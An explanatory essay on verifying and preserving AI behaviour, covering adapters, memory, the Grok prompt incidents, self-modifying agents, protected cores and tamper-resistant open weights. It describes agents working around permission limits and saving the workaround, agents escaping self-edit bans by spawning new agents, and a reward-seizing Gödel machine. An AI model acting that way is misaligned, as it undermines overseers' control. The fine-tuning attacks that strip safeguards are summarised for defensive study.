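An adapter can have a much larger effect than its size suggests. The product BA has as many entries as W, so it can shift the effective value of all 16.8 million weights. The shifts are not independent, because A first reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and everything the adapter adds depends on those 16. Despite this restriction, an adapter is enough for useful fine-tuning and for changing which requests a model refuses.

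Llama 3.1 8B has two matrices of this size in the attention mechanism of each of its 32 layers. Adapting all 64 at rank 16 takes about 8.4 million numbers, roughly a thousandth of the model's total. At two bytes each, they fit in a 17-megabyte file.

The HC1's behaviour can therefore change even though its weights are physically fixed. A hash of the built-in weights would be the same with or without an adapter. A buyer who wanted to rule out this kind of change would need a chip without adapter support, or one that loads only adapters with a valid signature. Removing adapter support would also take away a way for the developer to correct some faults without replacing the chip.

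### A frozen model with a growing memory

An assistant's behavior can change even when its weights and prompt are frozen. If it writes notes about its users after each session and reads them before the next, it may answer the same question differently in June than it did in January.

One could argue that an assistant that keeps notes is still fixed, because its rules for writing and using them never change. Its answers then depend in a fixed way on the current question and everything that happened before. This definition is reasonable, but it makes testing much harder, because a tester has to sample histories as well as questions. Just 20 independent yes-or-no notes have more than a million possible combinations. An agent that can edit its own control code is even harder to test, because the rules themselves can change.

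A developer can avoid the problem by starting every session from the same approved memory, but then the assistant can't retain what it learns about its users. The developer could also let the memory grow and repeat the tests at intervals, or restrict notes to harmless matters such as a user's preferred language. Live web search creates a similar problem, because someone else may edit a page the assistant reads even when its builders change nothing.

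### A changed prompt

The unauthorised edit that led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa changed only its prompt. According to xAI, someone made the edit at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025. It directed the bot that answers posts on X to give a specific response on a political topic, and Engadget reported that the bot did so even when users had asked about something else. Neowin (2025) noted that xAI did not say who was responsible. The company restored the earlier prompt and, according to The Decoder, promised a 24-hour monitoring team.

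If xAI's account is right, a hash of Grok's weights would have been the same before, during and after the incident. A hash of the prompt would have revealed the edit as soon as the bot loaded it, as long as the person who changed the prompt could not also change the recorded hash. The prompts that xAI publishes on GitHub, a website for sharing code, are weaker evidence. Outsiders can criticise the wording but cannot confirm that the published text is the text in use.

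A signed prompt would probably not have prevented Grok's next failure. On 7 July 2025 xAI updated code that feeds instructions to the bot and accidentally restored old ones. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed instructions not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to keep replies engaging. Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

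xAI did not describe this update as unauthorised. A system of signatures would presumably have accepted it, because the company itself had released the code. To prevent the failure, xAI would have had to test the complete set of instructions that reached the model, including those added by other parts of its software. Its engineers did this only afterwards, when they experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible.

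### A model with rounded weights

Operators often quantise a model's weights, which means rounding them so that they can be stored with fewer bits. The model then needs less memory and runs faster. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. Eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.004. Three bits allow only eight values, and the largest error rises to about 0.14. Practical methods reduce the error by choosing better values, but they still lose information.

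A re-quantised model has a completely different hash even if it gives nearly the same answers. Sometimes re-quantising also affects performance. The HC1 stores its copy of Llama in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that this copy performs somewhat worse than the same model on ordinary chips. heise online considers it unclear how much this matters in practice, especially for tasks more complex than simple conversation. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its next generation.

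For copyright purposes, the HC1 may well run the same model that Meta released, but for anyone relying on a safety test it runs a new version. The test measured how the model behaved with the original weights, and rounding them might affect a rare but important behaviour more than it affects the average score. The safest rule is to give every quantised version its own tests and signature. A developer can also publish the exact rounding procedure. If the procedure involves no randomness, anyone who holds the original weights can repeat it and check that nobody made other changes.

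### A service that switches models

A company that hosts several models can send each request to whichever one it chooses. It might use a cheaper model at busy times or a more cautious one for sensitive questions. OpenAI announced such a router when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. If a company does this without telling customers, they can get answers from a model they did not choose even when every model file is unaltered and correctly signed. Hardwired chips do not prevent this, because the server in front of them can send the request elsewhere.

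Customers can look for a switch by repeating a question and comparing the answers with those of a known copy. Suppose that the advertised model, when asked to call a coin toss, says "heads" 70 per cent of the time, while the substitute says it 50 per cent of the time. To make a difference of Δ equal to two standard errors, the customer needs about

n = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / Δ²

answers. If the company has replaced the model entirely, Δ is 0.2 and 21 answers are enough. If it diverts only one request in ten, Δ falls to 0.02 and the customer needs 2,100. The comparison also requires reliable reference answers, which are easy to get for an open-weight model and hard to get for one that only its developer hosts. Attestation would give stronger evidence if the machine that runs the approved model also signed each answer with a key tied to its attestation.

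### Which layers must be fixed together

A model's behaviour can be fixed even if it does not always give the same answer to the same question. A language model assigns a score to each possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random using them. The probability of a token is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If the only two possible tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 per cent at T = 1 but 73 per cent at T = 2, even though the weights and scores are the same.

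A workable definition is that behaviour is fixed if the probability of every answer to every request stays the same. These probabilities depend on more than the request:

P(answer | request) = F(request, θ, Σ, M)

Here θ stands for the weights as the chip uses them, including any adapters and rounding. Σ is the scaffold, which here includes the temperature, the context window and the rule that decides which model receives a request. M is the stored memory, together with anything the system looks up elsewhere. To guarantee fixed behaviour, a developer has to fix all three. The hardware matters less, though different chips may round intermediate results slightly differently, which occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

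A developer could list the hashes of all these parts in one signed document and treat any change to the list as a new version that needs testing. This is feasible today for a system that runs entirely on the developer's own machines and starts each session with the same memory. It is much harder for a company that builds on someone else's model. Ada's builders could freeze the Card, the tools and the stored conversations, but they would still depend on Anthropic to keep running the same version of Claude.

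## Systems that modify themselves or build successors

A signed list of a system's parts works well when people make the changes, because they can pause to test each new version. Some AI systems now rewrite their own prompts, tools, memory and code as they work. A developer could forbid this and lose the improvements, or allow it under a rule for which changes to accept.

### Accepting only proven improvements

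The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict rule of this kind in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms, or statements it takes as true, about its hardware, its environment, its own starting code and its utility function, which scores how well it will do. A typical utility function is the expected sum of future rewards:

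u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E stands for the average over possible futures. The proof searcher runs small programs that build proofs line by line. They can add a line only by citing an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so no invalid step can enter. Each proof concerns one candidate rewrite, and the machine makes the rewrite when it reaches the line

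u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the present code)

A system that keeps its current code might still find a better rewrite later. To be accepted, a rewrite therefore has to be better than waiting, as well as better than the current code.

A rewrite can replace any of the software, even the proof searcher, provided the old searcher has proved that the replacement is worthwhile. The protection comes from the chain of proofs, which is only as good as the initial axioms and utility function. For example, if utility is the sum of reward signals, a proof that the machine would gain by taking over the source of those signals would justify a rewrite just as well as a proof that a new algorithm is faster.

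Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must also ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. Some may have no proof, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others may have proofs that are too long for the machine's limited time and memory. Schmidhuber argued that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely adopt unproven changes after testing them. Nobody can derive from axioms whether a coding assistant will do better with an extra search tool, since that depends on the model's training and the tasks it receives.

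### Trusting an equally strong successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a further difficulty with proofs. They studied "tiling" agents, each of which approves building another much like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a parent system takes an action only if a formal theory T proves that the action achieves a goal G. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The parent cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because a useful successor will find solutions that the parent has not thought of. It needs a general argument:

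1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes achieves G.

The parent has to establish all of this within T, and it cannot establish step 2. Write □φ for "T proves φ". A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 states:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

So T can prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") only if it can already prove φ. The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence ψ that means "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and reason inside T. If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ, and combining the two gives a proof of φ. By the assumption, φ is then true. This shows that if T proves ψ, then φ, which is what ψ means. T has therefore proved ψ, and φ follows. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would also prove "0 = 1".

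The parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, a parent that uses T plus the assumption "T is sound" can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor must choose a still weaker theory for its own successor. A line of systems that starts with ten such assumptions stacked on top of T loses one in each generation and has none left after ten. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine would face it whenever a rewrite included a new proof searcher whose later discoveries the old one had to accept without checking.

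Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started from the proposal to accept the loss and allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety. This rule excludes much more than a few odd cases, because the obstacle can make it rule out successors that reason as well as their parents. The two researchers found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, especially for systems that deal in probabilities. All practical self-modifying systems accept changes on the basis of tests, so the theorem doesn't constrain them, but they also lack the certainty that a proof would provide.

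### Why a ban on self-editing is not enough

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated self-modification as a special case of building another agent. If a system cannot write to its own files but can write and run programs, it can write a new agent with the changes it would have made to itself, run it and hand over its work. The original is unchanged, so its hash still matches the approved one.

Ada is the assistant built on Claude, and a document called the Card defines its identity and values. Its builders could make the Card read-only. But if they also gave Ada a tool for running code and a password for calling Claude, it could start a second assistant with a different Card without changing or moving any weights.

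An effective ban would therefore have to cover starting new agents and training jobs, as well as editing existing files. This would make a coding agent less useful, because its purpose is to write and run programs. The ban is also hard to define, because many agents delegate parts of a task to temporary helpers with their own prompts. A developer might allow helpers that stop when the task ends and have no more permissions than the agent that started them. A ban that covers only self-editing still prevents accidental changes, and it may be enough for a system with no tools.

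### Testing changes instead of proving them

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats the following steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
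2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Over 80 rounds, performance rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The full system did better than two other versions that Zhang and colleagues ran, one in which the original agent made all the modifications and one in which each agent built only on the latest one. The features the full system added included better editing tools and a way to manage long inputs.

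The agents could edit only their own code, including prompts, tools and workflows. The weights were frozen, as were the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. All of the improvement on SWE-bench therefore came from edits to the code, and a hash of the weights could not have distinguished the weakest agent from the strongest. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights frozen because training a large model takes so much computation, but they envisage later agents that rewrite their own training scripts.

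Agents qualified for the archive on ability alone, so one that had become careless about permissions would have entered if it could still edit code. Safety therefore depended on the sandbox and human oversight.

The design also assumes that an agent that is better at coding is better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that this is not always true. Their system judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The finding also matters for safety testing, because a modest score for one version is weak evidence of how capable its descendants could become.

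Other designs keep fewer parts fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Ren and colleagues describe Gödel Agent as using "monkey patching", which means replacing parts of a program while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent as changing its own tools in the middle of a task. With such systems, developers may have no finished version to test before use.

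### Whether safe behaviour survives

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary safety failures from those that persist through self-improvement. In its example, a coding agent cannot finish a repair because it lacks permission to change a file, and it finds a way around the restriction. The failure ends with the task if the agent keeps no record, but if it saves the workaround as a reusable skill, it may use that skill in later tasks even after someone has deleted the original conversation.

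An agent can make itself less safe without an attacker, for example by summarising a successful method and leaving out the conditions that made it safe. Gong and colleagues cite TAME, a study of how memory goes wrong when one part of a system acts and another evaluates it, and EAL-Bench, which links unauthorised actions to false memories of having permission. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Tallam's test of restoring a self-description showed that such effects can persist, though a shift in style may be easier to produce than a loss of refusals.

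Most of this evidence comes from a single change or a short series of changes. Gong and colleagues caution that studies of deceptive or misaligned models do not by themselves establish drift across updates, and they leave open whether existing protections would survive a long sequence of different changes. Even a small loss per update could add up. If each update has an independent 1 per cent chance of removing a safeguard, and nothing restores it, the chance that the safeguard survives 80 updates is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent.

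To measure drift, Gong and colleagues propose testing successive versions with the same evaluator and in the same environment:

change in risk = r(new version) − r(old version)

Here r is the rate of one kind of failure, such as acting without permission. They recommend measuring each kind of harm separately and dividing the number of incidents by the number of opportunities, because an agent that handles twice as many tasks may cause twice as many incidents without becoming less safe.

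A developer who compares each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift. If the developer accepts any update that raises the failure rate by no more than one percentage point, 80 successive updates could raise it by 80 points without a rejection. The developer should therefore also compare every version with the original. Small changes take many tests to detect. For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent to equal two standard errors, the developer needs nearly 2,000 tests of each version. An agent that changes itself several times a day would need a largely automated test procedure, which would also need protection.

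### The protected core

In a protected-core design, an AI system can edit every part of itself except a designated core, and each edit takes effect only after passing the core's tests. The core contains at least the tests, the program that runs them, the permission settings, a log of changes and copies of earlier versions. It runs under an account, or preferably on a machine, that the system cannot write to. When the system submits a change, the core applies it to an isolated copy, runs the tests, and either signs the new version or discards it. The machine that runs the system loads only signed versions.

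The most important part to protect is the procedure for accepting changes. An unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, but Gong and colleagues point out that a weakened acceptance procedure can let in many more unsafe changes later. The protected core must also include anything the procedure depends on. If a language model judges the changes and the agent can edit that model's prompt, the agent can in effect edit the procedure.

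A fixed core would also, in principle, avoid the Löbian obstacle. A core that uses T plus the assumption that T is sound can approve any number of successors that use T, because the core, not the previous successor, approves each one. No generation therefore has to use a weaker theory than its parent.

A fixed check will keep repeating any mistake it contains. If it rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations, for example, it will favour the same unsafe shortcut in every round. People outside the system therefore need to control changes to the core so that they can correct mistakes. But those people, or anyone who steals their passwords, can also weaken the check.

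The Darwin Gödel Machine, a partial test of this design, showed that an agent can improve considerably while its weights and the selection procedure stay fixed. Its benchmark scores do not measure how well a core would withstand an agent that tried to change it, and its acceptance rule did not test for safety. Gong and colleagues' MemTX method applies a similar idea to memory alone. It separates writing a note from accepting it as true, and records each note's source so that people can correct later entries that depend on a bad one.

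*Countermind*, the security design with a read-only set of policies, is so far a concept and an evaluation plan. Its core would enforce fixed principles while a learning component adjusted the defences in response to attacks. The plan includes measuring how many attacks succeed, how many legitimate requests the system blocks and how much delay it adds. But the design assumes that its own components, the operating system and the hardware are uncompromised, and it does not cover insiders with privileged access, so it excludes many of the ways a protected core could fail.

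### When models help to build the next model

A protected core can keep one system within limits, but developers regularly replace their models. The next model has new weights and often new training data, code and tests. If the current model produces much of that material, it can influence its successor without altering itself. Freezing every model at release would not prevent changes from one model to the next. This applies Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's point about external successors to models built in a company's research department.

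In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes full autonomy as finding a problem, deciding what to do, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

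The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic assessed the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was.

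Using Claude as the judge is an obvious weakness, because it could inflate the figure by overestimating its own part in the work or lower it by missing informal help from AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The share of work also differs from the share of influence, because one decision about what to reward in training may affect the next model more than a thousand routine code fixes.

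METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a survey of model use for its sample size and the framing of its questions. The September index relies on work records instead, which answers part of that criticism. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely, so the absence of full autonomy is limited reassurance. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own staff (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude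 drives over 25% of its research and development*).

None of these figures shows that Claude has changed its successors in ways that Anthropic did not want. People at Anthropic still decide which models to train and release, so the line of models remains domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's criterion. They can also test each new model from scratch, whatever produced it. But their control depends on how well they can examine what goes into a model, and some influences are hard to see. Gong and colleagues cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through training data it generates, even though the data contains no explicit sign of the trait for a reader to find. A record of which model generated which data would at least let developers trace the trait once it appeared in tests.

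A developer can extend change control from the finished model to the process that produces it. Named people would approve changes to the training data, training code and tests, and keep some tests that no model helped write. This takes a lot of human time. By June 2026, Claude was writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code and human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

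The article connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people's review takes up a fraction h of the original time and AI makes everything else k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

With h = 0.2 and k = 10, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times faster. However large k becomes, the speed-up stays below five unless people review faster or review less. A company racing its rivals therefore has a reason to let models do more of the reviewing, and those models would then need the same protection from change as the rest of the core.

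## Released weights that resist modification

Signed versions, protected cores and change control all rely on machines that the developer controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, for example so that outside researchers can study it, gives up that control. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model with their own software, skip the signature checks and train it further, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves.

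### Why fine-tuning removes safeguards

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, after pre-training has given it most of its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023) on why this protection is weak. Fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, so a recipient of the weights can quickly bring the hidden abilities back with further fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* reports that safeguards added after pre-training have struggled to resist more than a few dozen steps of such retraining, where a step is one update of the weights from a small batch of examples.

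Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved applicants, but copies soon appeared on a file-sharing network. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) concluded from such cases that developers should expect weights to become public eventually and make the weights themselves as harmless as possible.

### Training against a simulated attacker

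Tamper-resistant training tries to find weights θ that minimise

L_permitted(θ) − λ × E[L_harmful(tune(θ))]

L is the loss, a number that grows as a model makes more or worse errors. L_permitted(θ) is the published model's loss on ordinary tasks. The function "tune" is an attacker's retraining, which turns the published weights θ into altered ones. L_harmful(tune(θ)) is the loss on harmful tasks after the attack, and it has a minus sign because the developer wants it to be high. E is the average over many possible attackers, who may use different data and settings.

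The number λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will trade for resistance. If λ is zero, the formula describes ordinary training. If λ is very large, the developer could score well by replacing the weights with random numbers, which would prevent misuse but make the model useless.

Nobody can write "tune" as a simple formula, because retraining is itself a long computation. Developers simulate it by running one training loop inside another:

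1. Copy the current weights.
2. In the inner loop, train the copy on harmful examples for a fixed number of steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure the copy's loss on other harmful examples.
4. In the outer loop, adjust the original weights so that a copy trained in this way would do worse, while the original still does well on ordinary tasks.
5. Discard the copy and repeat with another simulated attacker.

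To make the adjustment in step 4, the developer has to know how a small change in the original weights would affect the copy after its training. An exact calculation has to work back through every inner step, which takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut treats the attacker's changes as a fixed shift d:

tune(θ) = θ + d

A small change in θ then moves the copy by the same amount. The developer can work out which adjustment would make the copy worse at the harmful task and apply it to the original.

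Training is often compared to walking downhill in a landscape where height represents loss. Henderson and colleagues want to leave the model at a point where it can easily be trained to do well on ordinary tasks, but training it on a harmful task leads into a shallow hollow, where loss is still high. An attacker can still escape, for instance by resetting much of the network, but then loses much of the benefit of the original training.

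### Three early methods

Henderson and colleagues called their version a self-destructing model, although its weights stay intact. Their aim was to leave an attacker no better off than somebody who starts with random weights. For an attacker with n training examples, they measured

advantage = best score from the published weights − best score from random weights

Here "best" means the best result from any training settings the attacker has the resources to try. A perfect defence reduces the advantage to zero or less. They also defined a measure of how much computation the published weights save an attacker, but left testing it to later work.

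Henderson and colleagues experimented on a very small version of BERT, an early language model. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender. They replaced the pronouns in the biographies with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned the blocked task from ten examples. With an inner loop of 16 steps, an attacker who trained the protected model for up to 1,000 steps did only about as well on the blocked task as one who started from random weights. An older method without an inner loop had no visible effect. The protected model could still identify professions, but its training had included that task, and they did not test whether the model remained useful for others.

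*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the two loops to image models and called the goal "non-fine-tunable learning". Deng and colleagues found that simply maximising the usual loss made training unstable. That loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. The strength of the training signal on the score for that answer is 1 − p, which grows as the model gets worse, so the training can run out of control. *SOPHON* instead minimised −log(1 − p), for which the strength is p, so the signal fades as the model fails at the blocked task.

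The test used a classifier that could sort photographs into ten categories with 99.6 per cent accuracy. The blocked task was classifying CIFAR-10, a different set of small images in ten categories. After 5,000 steps of retraining, the unprotected model reached about 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a model trained from scratch reached 63 per cent. The protected model reached only 10 to 15 per cent, where guessing gives 10. Its accuracy on the original task fell to 96.2 per cent, which raised its errors from four to 38 per thousand images.

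The protection was weaker against a more persistent attacker. With two other standard training algorithms and two and a half times as many passes through the data, the protected model reached 76 and 79 per cent on CIFAR-10. This was better than training from scratch, though Deng and colleagues estimated that it took about ten times the effort.

Later in 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) applied the approach to Meta's language model Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its method, TAR, first adds an ordinary safeguard, then trains the model against simulated attacks. The main experiments used 750 outer training steps and simulated attacks of 64 steps.

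The choice of harmful loss mattered here too. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the usual loss, the model learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. Rewarding high entropy eventually disrupted the whole simulated attack.

They tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but don't ask for the most dangerous information. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25. The figures after retraining are averages over up to 26 attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default.

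| Restricted subject | Undefended model | TAR before retraining | TAR after retraining | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

In biosecurity, accuracy rose back to 61.3 per cent with the best of the other methods. TAR held it to about half the level of an undefended model, but lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR and 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

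Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's resistance varied when an attacker trained an adapter or used settings unlike those in the simulation. Training against simulated attackers generally has this weakness, because a real attacker can look for methods the simulation didn't include. The developer also has to know in advance which tasks to block, and has to collect examples of them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

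TAR is designed to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed dangerous material from the training data so the model would never learn it. An attacker would have to teach the model the missing facts rather than recover suppressed ones.

Their filter begins with a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. The filter flags any training document that contains at least two of these terms. More than 90 per cent of documents pass this check. The strictest version discards all the flagged documents, or 8.4 per cent of those used in pre-training. A milder version does the same in pre-training, but in a shorter final stage of training it uses a small classifier to restore flagged documents that are harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

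O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They measured the restricted knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. They noticed that anyone who always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a test in which the model saw only one answer at a time.

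The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the restricted subjects, more than ten times as much as the comparison safeguards could withstand. One of these, circuit breaking, trains adapters to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful material while leaving other processing alone. It quickly stopped working even when the retraining used ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' restricted knowledge. Filtering caused no loss in the tests of general ability.

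This is stronger evidence than TAR's, because the protection lasted longer and reduced ordinary ability less. But the retraining used only 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the models' original training. The result does not show how well the protection would hold up under ten or a hundred times as much retraining. The models were also weak by the standards of the time, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the public WMDP biology questions correctly. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from the general biology that the filter leaves in.

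Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both retraining and supplied information. They note that a person who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a plan that draws on hundreds of papers.

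O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protection by adding false information about the restricted subjects to the training data. This brought no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the restricted questions. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subjects to guess better.

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so a developer that later discovers that a subject is dangerous would have to train a new model to get the same protection. Filtering also works better against dangers that come from specific knowledge than against those that come from general abilities. A developer can remove papers on particular viruses, but the ability to write persuasive messages or find mistakes in code comes from large parts of the training data. Removing all that data would make the model much less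 useful.

### Tests by other teams

The inventors of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, and they may miss the ones that would break it. Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues questioned claims of durability in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi's team found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison partly for these reasons.

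A 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that research on defences against modification often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other teams tested the defences, the best result was several hundred steps.

Averaging test scores across attacks can hide one that succeeds. Suppose 25 of 26 attacks leave a model at 25 per cent on a test, and the last restores it to 70.5 per cent. The average is 26.8 per cent, which looks like almost complete protection. But an attacker can try all 26 and keep the model from the one that worked. The highest score is therefore a better measure of the risk from a determined attacker than the average, as long as the altered model is still usable.

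In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, most with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering and reported the worst case. For each combination of model and attack, they used an automated search to try 40 settings. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a general test. Without this limit, the search could have chosen a broken model that agreed to everything but could do little.

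All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before tampering, the model with TAR scored only about 18 per cent on the general test, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Tampering worked about as well on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, as it did on the small ones.

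Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four barely changed the average result of deliberate tampering on the two models already trained to follow instructions. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability, yet harmful answers largely persisted. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

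The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples in the data. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, Booster, for this attack, and it cut the harm score on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full attack. Resistance to mild tampering is still useful because customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its refusals, as happened in the same study.

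*TamperBench* covers safeguards that make a model refuse, so its results do not contradict those for data filtering. They do show why independent researchers should test filtering the same way, searching widely for the most effective attack. As of early 2026, there was good evidence that a determined person with access to the weights can remove trained refusals. Evidence that data filtering withstands such attempts was limited to one promising result with small models.

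### What counts as success

An attacker with unlimited time, data and computing power could ignore the published weights and train a new model, so no defence built into the weights can stop them. At best, a defence can make the published weights no more useful than random ones, which is the goal of Henderson and colleagues and the SOPHON team. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker will not spend a large fraction of the cost of pre-training.

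A realistic measure of success is therefore the cost of the attacker's cheapest option:

attacker's cost = min(C_retrain, C_scratch, C_other)

C_retrain is the cost of retraining the protected model, C_scratch is the cost of training a new one, and C_other is the cost of getting the same help elsewhere. If an equally capable model without the protection is available, C_other may be close to zero, and strengthening one developer's safeguard then adds almost no protection. Henderson and colleagues made the same point about access restrictions, which work only if every developer of a similar model adopts them.

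Tests so far have used only small amounts of retraining. The 10,000-step retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. The filtered models might resist much more, but this experiment shows only that they withstood an attack whose computation a hobbyist could afford. An attacker would also need skill and suitable data, which could cost more than the computation.

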